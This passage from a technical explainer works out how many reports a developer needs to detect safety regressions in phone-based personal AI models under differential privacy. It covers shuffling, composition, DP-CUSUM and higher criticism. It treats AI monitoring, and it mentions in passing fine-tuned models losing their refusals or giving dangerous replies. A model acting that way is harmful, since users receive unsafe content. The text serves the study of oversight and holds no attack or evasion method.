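where $d$ is the smallest total variation distance the test must detect. With 10 categories, $d$ = 0.005, ε = 0.1 and one observation per user, that comes to about 126 million, roughly a thousand times the rate for a trusted collector. If all the phones share a random seed, so that they can group the categories in the same random way, $k^{3/2}$ becomes $k$ and the figure drops to 40 million.

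For rare failures, combining observations can reduce the number of reports needed by more than a factor of $m$. The weekly bit in the running example combines about 100 replies. If each device instead reported on one randomly chosen reply, detecting the rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000 would take about 4.8 billion local reports at ε = 1. The weekly bit requires 10,000 times fewer reports because pooling 100 replies makes the gap 100 times as wide.

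Larger batches would further reduce the number of reports needed, up to a point. If each bit covered 1,000 replies, about 9.5% of healthy phones and 13.9% of regressed ones would have a flag, and the test would need about 6,800 reports at ε = 1. Someone who gets 100 replies a week would then send one report every ten weeks. The calculation also assumes that every model fails at the same rate and that replies fail independently. If one user in a hundred accounted for all the flags, larger batches would not help. Per-reply false flags also accumulate as the batch grows.

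The coin-bias result that Canonne, Gentle and Singhal build on also requires a minimum number of users, on the order of log(m)/ε², however much data each one holds. Even if every phone started with the correct answer to whether the whole fleet had regressed, the collector would need about 1,300 randomised answers at ε = 0.1 to meet the running example's standard.

### Shuffling

Local privacy requires many reports because the collector can link each bit to a phone, so each bit has to be safe on its own. *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2018) analysed a system that removes this link. Each phone usually sends its true bit but occasionally sends a random one. An intermediary called a shuffler collects the messages and forwards them in random order. The collector then learns only the number of 1s, so only that total needs protection.

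The same random bits can hide a change in any user's data, so the number needed does not grow with the size of the fleet. Cheu and colleagues prove that about (64/ε²)·log(4/δ) random bits are enough for a large fleet, where δ is the small extra probability allowed by the looser form of differential privacy. The typical error in the count is then of order √(log(1/δ))/ε, compared with 1/ε under central privacy and √n/ε under local privacy.

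Later proofs need less noise. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) gives the state of the art for converting a local budget $\varepsilon_L$ into the budget ε after shuffling $n$ reports. With $w$ standing for $e^{\varepsilon_L}$, the two are related by

$$e^{\varepsilon}=1+\frac4n+4(w-1)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n(w+1)}}.$$

With δ set to one in a million, the running example needs about 12,700 shuffled reports at ε = 1. Each phone then uses a local budget of about 4.4 and flips its bit 1.2% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the example needs about 143,000 reports. With the constants that Cheu and colleagues proved, it would need about 20,000 reports at ε = 1 and 240,000 at ε = 0.1.

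The table uses the normal approximation throughout. Without any privacy noise, the test needs about 6,000 reports.

| Privacy budget | Central privacy | Shuffled reports (δ = one in a million) | Local privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 6,200 | 12,700 | 485,000 |
| ε = 0.1 | 13,700 | 143,000 | 52 million |
| ε = 0.01 | 105,000 | 1.3 million | 5.2 billion |

Some of the remaining gap between shuffled and central privacy is due to loose proofs. At ε = 1, the formula requires about 157 flipped bits among the 12,700. Applying the analysis in *Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy* (Shvets, 2026) suggests that about 35 would be enough, which would reduce the number of reports needed to roughly 8,300. The analysis describes the limit for very large fleets, so a developer would have to verify the guarantee for the actual number of phones. Shvets also proves that randomised response is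 not always the best way to send one message per user through a shuffler, but its disadvantage becomes negligible as δ approaches zero.

The guarantee depends on the shuffler and the collector not colluding. In the usual design, described in *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025), phones encrypt their bits with the collector's public key, so the shuffler can identify each message's sender but cannot read the message. The collector then decrypts the messages without learning who sent them. If the two collude, only the local guarantee remains. With a local budget of 4.4, a 1% suspicion about one user could rise to about 45%. Cheu and colleagues suggest passing the messages through a chain of servers, which works as long as at least one of them shuffles honestly.

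Enough honest phones must also take part, because the random bits in their messages help hide each user. Missing messages leave fewer of these bits and so weaken the privacy guarantee. Fake messages can corrupt the count, but they do not weaken the guarantee if they are independent of the honest users' data. The formula above also holds only when $n$ is large enough for the chosen local budget. For phones set up to reach ε = 1 with 12,700 reports, it does not guarantee any benefit from shuffling if fewer than about 9,400 arrive. A well-designed system would therefore hold each batch until enough reports arrive.

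### Splitting the noise among devices

Secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the reports, can replace the shuffler. Feldman and colleagues point out that the privacy guarantee from shuffling also covers anything computed from the shuffled messages, including their sum. Phones can therefore send the same randomised bits as they would with a shuffler and get the same accuracy.

The phones can do better by dividing the central test's noise among themselves, as Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described in 2006 in *Our Data, Ourselves*. The main part of that noise is the difference of two geometric variables. Each geometric variable is the sum of $n$ independent negative binomial variables with shape parameter $1/n$, so each phone draws two of these negative binomial variables, adds one to its bit and subtracts the other. The sum then contains exactly the noise that a trusted collector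 would have added, so the central column of the table applies. At ε = 0.1, fewer than five phones in the whole fleet, on average, add nonzero noise.

Almost every phone therefore submits its true bit, and only the cryptography hides it. If secure aggregation fails, there is almost no local noise to protect the bit, unlike with randomised response. Protection also weakens when phones drop out or reveal their noise to the collector. The developer can compensate by having every phone add more noise. If the guarantee must hold even when a third of the phones' noise is lost, the variance of the total noise rises by half when every phone takes part. At ε = 0.1, that increases the requirement from about 13,700 reports to 15,900, still far below 52 million.

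## Monitoring week after week on a limited privacy budget

The report counts so far are for a single test, but a developer would want to keep testing as long as the fleet exists. Every new result uses more of each user's privacy budget and creates another chance of a false alarm.

### How weekly budgets add up

Suppose the collector publishes one noisy total a week, each with ε = 1. A user who reports all year contributes to all 52 totals. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives a short proof that the budgets add up. The noise in different weeks is independent, so the probability of the whole series is the product of the weekly probabilities. Changing one user's data changes each weekly probability by a factor of at most e¹, so it can change the product by a factor of up to e⁵². A budget of 52 gives no meaningful protection. To keep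 the year's total at 1, the developer can use an ε of only 1/52, or about 0.019, each week.

Simple addition is exact in the worst case, but the worst case is extraordinarily unlikely. In Steinke's example, one user's data raises every total by 1, and the full factor appears only if all the noise draws are positive. For 52 draws, the chance of that is 1 in 2⁵². The looser guarantee with δ lets the developer ignore such events. The usual formula for doing so, known as advanced composition, appears in Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*. After $k$ weeks at ε each, the total is

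$$k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

When ε is small, the second term dominates, and it grows only with the square root of the number of weeks. With δ at one in a million, a yearly budget of 1 allows about 0.0255 a week, a third more than simple addition allows. For large weekly budgets, the formula gives a worse bound than simple addition. At ε = 1 a week, it gives a yearly total of 127, compared with 52 from simple addition.

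Kairouz and colleagues also worked out the best guarantee that holds for every sequence of private mechanisms, which allows a privacy budget of about 0.034 a week. Gaussian noise does better still. Steinke's exact analysis shows that publishing 52 totals with Gaussian noise reveals as much about a user as publishing one total with noise smaller by a factor of √52, or about 7.2. Noise with a standard deviation of about 30 on each weekly total therefore protects a user over the whole year as well as noise with a standard deviation of about 4.2 would for a single total.

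The table applies these methods to a yearly privacy budget of 1. The last column gives the bell-curve estimate of how many reports per week the collector needs to detect the running example's regression within one week.

| Method | ε per week | Standard deviation of weekly noise | Reports needed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition, Laplace noise | 0.019 | 74 | 56,000 |
| Advanced composition, Laplace noise | 0.0255 | 55 | 43,000 |
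| Optimal composition, Laplace noise | 0.034 | 42 | 34,000 |
| Gaussian noise | not applicable | 30 | 25,000 |

A large fleet with a trusted collector has enough reports for any of these. Under local privacy, a weekly budget of 0.019 would require about 1.4 billion reports every week. *Locally private online change point detection* (2021) finds a similar penalty for continuous monitoring, with a detection delay that grows as 1/ε².

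Weekly reporting works better than trying to save budget by asking each user to report in only one week of the year, at ε = 1. Reporting once a year would make the noise on each total 52 times smaller, but it would shrink the rise in flags by the same factor, and a sample of one user in 52 varies more by chance.

### Running counts and the tree method

A developer may also want a running count of all flags since monitoring began. If the collector added separate noise to each of 52 weekly running counts, a flag from the first week would affect all 52. Protecting that flag at ε = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 74 on every count.

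The binary tree method reduces this by counting flags in blocks. Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024), in *Count on Your Elders*, describe it in a form that works like this for 52 weeks:

1. The collector counts the flags in each single week, then in blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks.
2. It adds Laplace noise to every block once. A report falls into at most six blocks, one of each length, so noise of scale 6/ε protects it.
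3. To get a running count, it adds up the largest blocks that fit. The count for week 22 is the sum of the blocks for weeks 1–16, 17–20 and 21–22.

The binary form of the week number determines which blocks to add. Week 22 is 10110 in binary, so its running count is the sum of blocks covering 16, 4 and 2 weeks. Each running count needs at most one block of each length, so it contains only a few noise draws. At ε = 1, the count for week 22 has a noise standard deviation of about 15, compared with 74.

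An even simpler method works better for one year of weekly data. The collector can add noise of scale 1/ε to each weekly total and sum the totals. Each report affects only one weekly total. At ε = 1, the running count after 52 weeks has a noise standard deviation of about 10. The tree method has a lower average squared error only beyond about 1,000 periods. If the collector updated the count after every one of a million reports, the typical error would be about 90 with a tree and 1,000 with a simple sum.

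Later versions reduce the tree's error further. Andersson and colleagues split each block into more than two parts and sometimes subtract a block instead of adding several. For instance, the count for the first eight of nine weeks is the nine-week total minus the last week's count. *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (Arkhipov and Kalinin, 2026) replaces the tree with a numerically optimised way of combining noisy sums. For long streams, its worst-case squared error is about 25 times smaller than the original tree's, so the typical error is about five times smaller.

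The tree method's error can be improved by at most a constant factor. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that the expected largest error over $n$ counts must grow at least as fast as (log n)²/ε, which the tree method achieves. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) proves that the tree is also optimal up to a constant factor for squared error. These methods generally need to know the number of periods in advance. *Private Continual Counting of Unbounded Streams* (Jacobsen and Fawaz, 2025) removes that requirement, which suits a monitor with no planned end date.

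### The classical CUSUM detector

Testing each week separately wastes evidence, because a slightly worse fleet could pass ten weekly tests in a row. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", combines evidence across reports. It keeps a running score $S_t$, which it updates after each report $X_t$:

$$S_t=\max(0,S_{t-1})+\ell(X_t),\qquad \ell(x)=\log\frac{\Pr(x\mid\text{regressed})}{\Pr(x\mid\text{healthy})}.$$

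In the running example, a flag adds 0.405 to the score and a report without a flag subtracts 0.005. A healthy fleet's score tends to fall, so the detector resets negative values to zero. Otherwise, good weeks could push the score far enough below zero to hide a later regression. In a regressed fleet, the score rises by an average of about 0.0011 per report, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two kinds of fleet, written $I_0$. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $b$.

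The false-alarm rate of a single test is a poor measure of a detector that runs indefinitely, so statisticians use two other measures. The average run length is the expected number of reports before a false alarm in a healthy fleet. The detection delay is the expected number of reports between the start of a regression and the alarm. A higher threshold increases both. If the developer knows the healthy and regressed flag rates, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given average run length.

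A threshold of log γ is high enough to keep the average run length at or above γ, and the delay is then about log γ/$I_0$. When γ is a million reports, this formula gives a delay of about 12,600 reports, but it is accurate only for very long run lengths. For the running example, a closer approximation gives a sufficient threshold of about 6.7 and a delay of about 5,400 reports.

A monitor with an average run length of a million reports would have a false alarm about every ten weeks in a fleet that sends 100,000 reports a week.

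### Adding privacy to CUSUM

The time of a CUSUM alarm can reveal someone's data. If the score is just below the threshold, a single flag triggers the alarm, and anyone who knows the other reports can infer who sent it. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, propose DP-CUSUM, which a trusted collector would run as follows:

1. Find the sensitivity Δ, the largest difference that changing one report can make to ℓ. In the running example, it is 0.405 + 0.005, or about 0.41.
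2. Draw one number $W$ from a Laplace distribution of scale 2Δ/ε, and use $b+W$ as the threshold for the whole run.
3. After each report, update the ordinary CUSUM score $S_t$.
4. Draw a new number $Z_t$ from the same Laplace distribution, and raise an alarm if $S_t+Z_t\ge b+W$.
5. If there is no alarm, wait for the next report. The next update starts from the exact score, so noise does not build up in it.

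The collector must keep the score and both kinds of noise secret. It publishes only the time of the alarm.

The privacy proof shows why the threshold needs noise too. Changing one report changes the score by at most Δ at every later time. An alarm at report 5,000 also reveals that the first 4,999 comparisons did not trigger one, and accounting for each of those separately would quickly use up the budget. But a single shift of at most Δ in the threshold noise compensates for the changed report in all the earlier comparisons, and it changes the probability by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. A similar shift in the newest $Z_t$ compensates for the change at the time of the alarm and uses the other half of the budget. The total is therefore ε, no matter how long the detector has been running.

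Xie and Zhang prove that the average run length is at least

$$\frac{e^{hb-2}}{4(b+1)^2},\qquad h=\min\left\{\frac{\varepsilon}{2\Delta},\,1\right\}.$$

The developer chooses the required run length and solves for $b$. A smaller ε makes $h$ smaller and so requires a higher threshold. Xie and Zhang also prove that the expected delay is at most

$$\frac{b}{I_0}+\frac{4\Delta\sqrt b}{I_0^{3/2}\,\varepsilon}+C,$$

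where $C$ depends on ε, Δ and $I_0$ but not on $b$.

If ε is at least 2Δ, then $h$ is 1, and the delay approaches log γ/$I_0$ as the required run length γ goes to infinity, as it does for ordinary CUSUM. Privacy then adds no delay to first order, meaning that the ratio of the two delays approaches 1. The running example requires ε ≥ 0.82. Larger regressions require a larger ε, because each flag is stronger evidence and so takes more noise to hide. For a rise from 1% to 2%, ε must be at least 1.4.

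Simulations support the condition. Xie and Zhang ran 10,000 trials per setting on Laplace-distributed data whose mean shifted from 0 to 0.2, which makes 2Δ equal to 0.8. At ε = 0.8 and ε = 1, detection delays were close to those of ordinary CUSUM, and they were longer at smaller budgets. A shift to 0.5, which makes 2Δ equal to 2, gave the same pattern around ε = 2.

DP-CUSUM had a shorter detection delay than an earlier private method at every privacy level tested, especially when the required run length was long. The earlier method repeatedly searches a sliding window of 700 observations for a change, adding noise of scale 4Δ/ε to the statistic and 8Δ/ε to the threshold.

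The simulated changes were much easier to detect than the running example's regression, because each observation carried about 17 times as much information for the smaller shift and 97 times as much for the larger one. A window of 700 reports would be nearly useless for the running example, since it would contain about 7 flags if the fleet were healthy and 10 or 11 if it had regressed. A developer would choose a much longer window, so the simulated gap between the methods may not hold for the running example.

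Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, extend the detector to several streams of data.

### The delay bound for rare flags

For safety flags, the bound is far too loose to predict the delay. The table gives the bound's terms for the running example with an average run length of at least a million reports.

| Term, in reports | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
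|---|---|---|
| b/I₀ | 21,600 | 211,000 |
| Term with √b | 220,000 | 6.9 million |
| Constant C | 280 million | 2.8 billion |

The claim that privacy carries no penalty applies only to the first row, so asymptotic optimality guarantees very little here. At ε = 1, the condition ε ≥ 0.82 holds, but the second term is ten times the first. The first term would equal the second only at a threshold of about 2,460, which corresponds to an average run length with more than a thousand digits. The constant is larger than both, though it becomes negligible by comparison as the run length goes to infinity. All three terms have powers of $I_0$ in the denominator, and $I_0$ is tiny when flags are rare and the rise is small.

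These numbers are upper limits on the expected delay, and the actual delay should be far shorter. Suppose that ε = 0.1, where the noise has scale 8.2, and that the threshold is 108 and its own noise happens to be zero. A healthy fleet's score stays near zero, so the noise on any one report has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing an alarm. After a regression, the score climbs by about 33 over 30,000 reports, which raises the chance of an alarm on each report to about 1 in 16,000, so an alarm is likely around then. A similar estimate for ε = 1 gives roughly 6,000 reports, close to the 5,400 for CUSUM without privacy.

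Noise in the alarm threshold makes individual monitors less predictable. With the same settings at ε = 0.1, about one monitor in 20 would get a threshold low enough to make false alarms at least ten times as frequent, and another one in 20 would get a threshold high enough to delay detection by at least 17,000 more reports.

When ε is below 2Δ, this noise also makes the average run length useless for choosing a threshold. The probability density of threshold noise of size $w$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\varepsilon w/2\Delta}$, but the resulting run length grows in proportion to $e^{\varepsilon w/2\Delta}$. The two effects cancel, so very rare, very high thresholds make the average infinite for any $b$. A detector could satisfy any requirement on average run length and still raise a false alarm within minutes in most runs. Xie and Zhang's lower bound remains true, but at small ε a few extreme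 runs could dominate their simulated averages. A developer would do better to limit the probability of a false alarm within a fixed period, such as a year.

### One report or one user

DP-CUSUM's guarantee applies to any two streams that differ in a single report, so it provides event-level privacy. In the running example, the protected event is one user's bit for one week. Bairaktari and colleagues make a matching assumption for running counts, that each person contributes to at most one event.

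Real users report repeatedly, and a privacy budget of ε for one report becomes kε for $k$ reports, as Harrison and Leeman note. If a detector runs at ε = 0.1 per report, a user who reports weekly has a total ε of 5.2 after one year and 52 after ten. The total doesn't depend on how many alarms are published, because all of a user's reports can influence the timing of a single alarm.

Whether the condition ε ≥ 2Δ is realistic also depends on the unit of privacy. A budget of 0.82 per report adds up to about 43 a year for someone who reports every week. If the developer wants a yearly budget of 1 for each user, DP-CUSUM has to run at about 0.019 per report, less than a fortieth of what the condition requires. The first term of the delay bound is then about 1.2 million reports for an average run length of a million.

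### A simple detector on noisy weekly totals

The collector could publish 52 noisy weekly totals instead of running DP-CUSUM, and let the developer look for a rise. It would add Laplace noise of scale 52 to each total so that each user's weekly privacy losses add up to at most 1 over the year.

Suppose the fleet sends 100,000 reports a week, with an average of 1,000 flags when it is healthy and 1,500 when it has regressed. The privacy noise has a standard deviation of 74, and chance variation in a healthy fleet has a standard deviation of about 32. Raising an alarm whenever the noisy total exceeds 1,300 would give about one false alarm every ten years and catch about 98% of regressions in their first full week. By the rough method used above, DP-CUSUM with the same yearly budget per user and the same false alarm rate would need about 260,000 reports, or two and a half weeks, to detect a regression.

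A fleet with 10,000 reports a week is harder to monitor, because the regression adds only 50 flags to each total. The developer can run an ordinary CUSUM on the noisy totals. Each week, the developer adds the total minus 125, the midpoint between the healthy and regressed averages, to a running sum, and resets the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero. With one false alarm every ten years, the bell-curve estimate of the delay is about 17 weeks, and the rough estimate for DP-CUSUM is about the same. Gaussian noise with δ at one in a million would reduce the delay on weekly totals to about five weeks.

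DP-CUSUM is faster if the developer needs to protect only single reports. At ε = 1, its estimated 6,000 reports would arrive in about ten hours in the larger fleet, whereas a weekly total is available only at the end of the week. Daily totals would narrow that gap without using more of the budget if each user still reported once a week, because each report would count towards only one day's total.

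Weekly totals are also more useful than DP-CUSUM's output after an alarm. Because the totals are already private, the developer can reuse them to look for regressions of other sizes, or to estimate when the regression began and check whether that coincides with a software update. DP-CUSUM publishes only the time of the alarm, so finding the start of a regression would require another private analysis of the exact reports. Canonne and colleagues prove that such an analysis can locate the change with an error of at most a constant times the number of reports a one-off test needs.

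## When only a few users' models have regressed

A regression could affect a few users severely and the rest not at all, whereas the running example assumes a small rise for every user. Personal models learn from different people's data, and in the fine-tuning experiments, some harmless datasets removed most refusals while others left them intact.

If the weekly chance of a flag rises by $d$ in a share $\pi$ of the models, the fleet's average flag rate rises by only $\pi d$. Suppose 1% of users go from a 1% weekly chance of a flag to a 50% chance. The average rises by 0.01 × 49 points, to 1.49%, which is almost the same as if every user had gone from 1% to 1.5%. In a million weekly reports, one per user, the two cases differ by 100 flags, which is less than the count's standard deviation of about 120. A developer who sees the rise can't tell whether all the models have become slightly worse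 or 10,000 of them have become much worse.

The weekly count of flags doesn't reliably reveal regressions in smaller groups. With a million reports from a healthy fleet, the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100. It has to rise by about 360 to meet the running example's standard. Each badly affected user adds 0.49 flags on average, so meeting the standard takes about 740 such users. Privacy noise from a trusted collector hardly changes that number, even at ε = 0.1. If each phone adds its own noise at ε = 1, the number rises to about 7,100.

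### The limit on any private test

Better statistics can reduce the 740, but only so far. Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved the limit for one person: if a test about that person's data has a given false-alarm rate, its power is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times that rate. Replacing one user's data after another extends this to $k$ affected users. As with the changed reports in the trusted-collector bound, each replacement multiplies the probability of an alarm by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, whatever the other users' data happen to be. It follows that

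$$\text{power}\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}\times\text{false-alarm rate}.$$

At a 1% false-alarm rate and ε = 1, a test catches one user's failure at most 2.7% of the time. Reaching a given power requires at least ln(power/false-alarm rate)/ε affected users. For 90% power at the same false-alarm rate, the logarithm is 4.5, so the developer needs at least 5 affected users at ε = 1, or 45 at ε = 0.1. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) rearranges the same bound for a single record to find the smallest ε compatible with a chosen power.

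The true minimum is slightly higher, because differential privacy also restricts how fast the probability of *no* alarm can fall. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) states both restrictions for one person. Applying both at every replacement raises the minimum to 6 users at ε = 1 and 56 at ε = 0.1.

The inequality doesn't depend on the size of the fleet or the severity of the failure, so the same limit applies to detecting a model that starts explaining how to make nerve agents as to detecting one that starts swearing. A sealed enclave doesn't help, because the limit applies to any output that leaves the enclave, even a single alarm computed from exact reports.

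Waiting helps only if the developer uses more privacy budget. *Distribution-Invariant Differential Privacy* (2021) shows that with $M$ private releases at ε each, the detection limit for one person rises to $e^{M\varepsilon}$ times the false-alarm rate. Fifty-two weekly totals at ε = 1 each could therefore expose one user's persistently failing model, but they could also expose anything else in that user's reports. If the budget for the whole year is ε = 1, the 2.7% limit applies to all 52 totals combined.

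The privacy guarantee that limits how well a snoop can tell whether a particular person got unsafe replies also limits how well a developer can tell whether that person's model has regressed. Both are running the same test, so any method that worked for the developer would also work for the snoop.

Anomaly detection researchers faced the same conflict earlier. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks" and counts outliers instead of identifying them. According to *DPOAD* (2022), most methods that identify individual anomalies rely on a weaker definition of privacy. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015) splits the population into protected people, who get a mathematical privacy guarantee, and targeted people, whom the algorithm may identify. For personal models, this approach would remove protection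 from users because their models had failed, and a failure may well reflect something sensitive in their data.

### Splitting the fleet

A developer can reduce dilution without breaking the privacy guarantee by counting flags separately for each language, adapter type or version of the base model. Suppose an update reaches 1% of a million phones and raises their flag rate from 1% to 1.5%. This adds 50 flags to the fleet total, or half of that total's standard deviation. In a separate count for those 10,000 phones, flags rise from about 100 to 150, and a test at ε = 1 with a 1% false-alarm rate catches the change about 98% of the time.

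If each user belongs to exactly one group, the separate counts need no extra privacy budget. Cummings and colleagues describe the rule behind this, called parallel composition. When private methods run on separate sets of people, the overall ε is the largest one used, not the sum. The rule assumes group membership isn't secret. If the guarantee must also hide which language someone uses, each count needs twice as much noise, as with categories of failure.

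Overlapping splits must share the privacy budget. If every user is counted in three separate tables, by language, adapter type and version, each table gets a third of the budget. A single table with a cell for each combination avoids this, but many of its cells will have few users. With 400 cells and a total false-alarm rate of 1%, each cell can have a rate of only 0.0025%. By the simple limit, an alarm with 90% power at ε = 0.1 then requires at least 105 affected users, so a cell with 100 users could not reach that power even if every model in it had regressed.

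Existing systems mostly handle small cells by hiding them. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's system, which groups reports by attributes such as city before adding them up and lets the analyst set ε and a minimum group size. *Federated KPI Aggregation with Local Privacy Constraints and Coordinated OLAP Roll-Ups* (2026) compares deleting small cells with merging them into coarser ones. Deletion keeps the detail but discards people's contributions, so a safety monitor that used it would miss speakers of rare languages. Merging keeps their contributions but loses detail, which would again dilute any regression among them. Bharadwaj and Cormode (2021) acknowledge in *Sample and Threshold Differential Privacy* that privacy guarantees may obscure minorities and outliers.

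The developer should also fix the list of groups in advance. If users can install adapters the developer doesn't know about, the appearance of a group's name may be enough to reveal that somebody is using that adapter. *DP-SIPS* (2023) addresses this problem, where a system must find the list of groups privately before publishing anything about them.

Watching many groups also means running many tests. With 100 groups of 10,000 phones, keeping the total false-alarm rate at 1% limits each test to 0.01%, which lowers the chance of detecting the faulty update from about 98% to 80%. A developer with staff to investigate alarms might prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2015) gives a private method for this, and *Differentially Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2018) proves that the rate is controlled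 under different assumptions from those common in earlier work. According to the 2015 paper, the main difficulty is that one person's data affects every test. This happens when splits overlap but not when groups are separate.

Splitting users into groups can make a regression harder to detect when the affected users are spread across the groups. If 740 badly affected users are distributed evenly over 100 groups, each group gets about four extra flags and none raises an alarm. The developer can add the noisy counts together to estimate the fleet total. The added noise is harmless at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.1 the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 141, and the number of affected users needed for detection rises from 740 to about 1,300.

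### Counting severe cases

Developers can split a fleet by cause only if they have thought of the cause. They can also split it by severity, which can be measured only on the phone. Each phone runs fixed test questions, calculates its failure rate and reports which range the rate falls in. The developer then sees a noisy histogram of these reports. A severe regression in a few models barely changes the average failure rate, but it adds phones to the top range, which is almost empty in a healthy fleet.

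*Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) uses private histograms to evaluate classifiers across many devices, and notes that the noise does not depend on how much the data differ between devices. Laplace noise of scale 2/ε on each count is again enough. If the developer cares only about the top range, each phone can send a single bit, which reduces the scale to 1/ε.

Suppose a healthy model has a 1% chance of failing each of 100 test questions, independently. Its chance of failing seven or more is about 7 in 100,000. That chance rises to 88% for a model that fails each question 10% of the time, and to nearly 100% for one that fails each question half the time.

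A phone without test questions can look for repeated flags instead. A user with a 50% chance of a flag each week has a 69% chance of getting flags in at least two of four weeks, compared with 0.06% for a user whose weekly chance is 1%. The table shows how many badly affected users a fleet of a million phones must contain for the regression to be detected at the running example's standard. In the first two rows, "badly affected" means having a 50% weekly chance of a flag, and in the last it means failing half the test questions. The privacy budget applies to each report, regardless of the period the report covers.

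| What each phone reports | Central, ε = 1 | Central, ε = 0.1 | Local, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag this week | 740 | 740 | 7,100 |
| Flags in at least two of four weeks | 130 | 150 | 5,000 |
| At least seven failures on 100 test questions | 32 | 62 | 3,500 |

At ε = 0.1, the last method comes close to 56, the minimum for any private test. At ε = 1, it is well above the minimum of 6, because about 70 healthy phones also fail seven questions by chance.

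These figures assume that failures in healthy models are independent. If 1% of users trigger the classifier every week with harmless questions, the repeated-flag count will always include them. A developer would have to measure the rate of severe cases among healthy models rather than calculate it from the average.

### Higher criticism

The threshold of seven failures was a guess about what a bad model looks like. Higher criticism is a statistical method for detecting a few moderately strong signals among many without such a guess. It began with a story that John Tukey told students in 1976, in which a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud to find 11 significant at the 5% level, until an older colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

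Tukey proposed measuring whether the *number* of significant results is surprising. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, extended this from the 5% level to a whole range of levels. Suppose each of $n$ phones has a p-value for its own model, and write $F_n(t)$ for the share of phones whose p-value is at most $t$. The statistic is

$$\mathrm{HC}^*=\max_{0<t\le t_0}\frac{\sqrt n\,\bigl(F_n(t)-t\bigr)}{\sqrt{t(1-t)}}.$$

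At each level, it compares the observed share of significant phones with the expected share, in standard deviations, and it keeps the largest excess.

For example, suppose a million phones have scores that follow a bell curve, except that 250 of them score 2.6 standard deviations too high. The sum of all scores rises by 650, less than its standard deviation of 1,000. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) makes the general point that most tests based on averages and similar moments have no power against such rare signals. The number of phones scoring more than four standard deviations above the mean reveals the change much better, because it rises from about 32 to 52, or 3.6 times its own standard deviation.

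Donoho and Jin credit the mathematician Yuri Ingster with working out how weak the signals can be. If a share $n^{-\beta}$ of the phones has scores shifted by $\sqrt{2r\log n}$, detection is possible in very large fleets when $r$ exceeds

$$\rho(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34,\\[2pt](1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1.\end{cases}$$

Below this boundary every test fails. Donoho and Jin proved that above it higher criticism succeeds without knowing β or $r$. For 250 affected phones in a million, β is 0.6 and the boundary is a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations. A test based only on the worst phone needs a shift of about 1.9. These limits hold as $n$ goes to infinity, so a real fleet would need somewhat stronger signals. Cai and Wu showed that higher criticism remains optimal for many distributions other than the bell curve. Its optimality is less clear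 with several measurements per phone, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021).

Adding noise to HC* does not make it private, because one phone can change it without limit. In a fleet of a million, a single p-value of one in a trillion raises the statistic to about 1,000. Awan and Wang (2022), in *Differentially Private Kolmogorov-Smirnov-Type Tests*, found the same problem with the Anderson–Darling statistic, which also gives extra weight to the tails. Their private tests use unweighted comparisons. One of these, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. One person can change it by at most 1/n, so it needs very little noise. However, it is poor at detecting rare failures, because chance alone produces gaps of about 1/√n. In a million-phone fleet, well over 1,000 users would have to be affected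 for the regression to stand out.

A simple repair is to ignore levels below some minimum $t_1$. One phone can then change the statistic by at most $1/\sqrt{n\,t_1(1-t_1)}$. With a million phones and $t_1$ at one in 10,000, this bound is 0.1, so adding Laplace noise of scale 0.1/ε gives ε-differential privacy. The noise is negligible at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.1 it has a standard deviation of 1.4 and could hide a modest signal. Nobody appears to have worked out how close this version comes to Ingster's boundary.

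Adding noise for privacy also lowers the best threshold for counting phones. With a threshold of four standard deviations, privacy noise at ε = 0.1 reduces the signal in the example from 3.6 standard deviations to 1.3. Lowering the threshold to 3.25 raises the signal to 2.3, because more of the affected phones are counted and the privacy noise stays the same.

*Minimax signal detection in regression under differential privacy* (Hung, 2026) comes closest to a theory of sparse signals under differential privacy. It includes what Hung believes is the first account of private sparse mean testing with a trusted collector. In that problem, each user contributes many measurements, and the average of a few of those measurements shifts. When few measurements change, privacy adds only a term of 1/(nε) to the smallest detectable shift, up to logarithmic factors, however many measurements there are in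 total. A developer whose phones score a hundred types of failure could use such a result to detect a change in two of those types, but it does not cover a change in only two of the users.

### A detector for several streams

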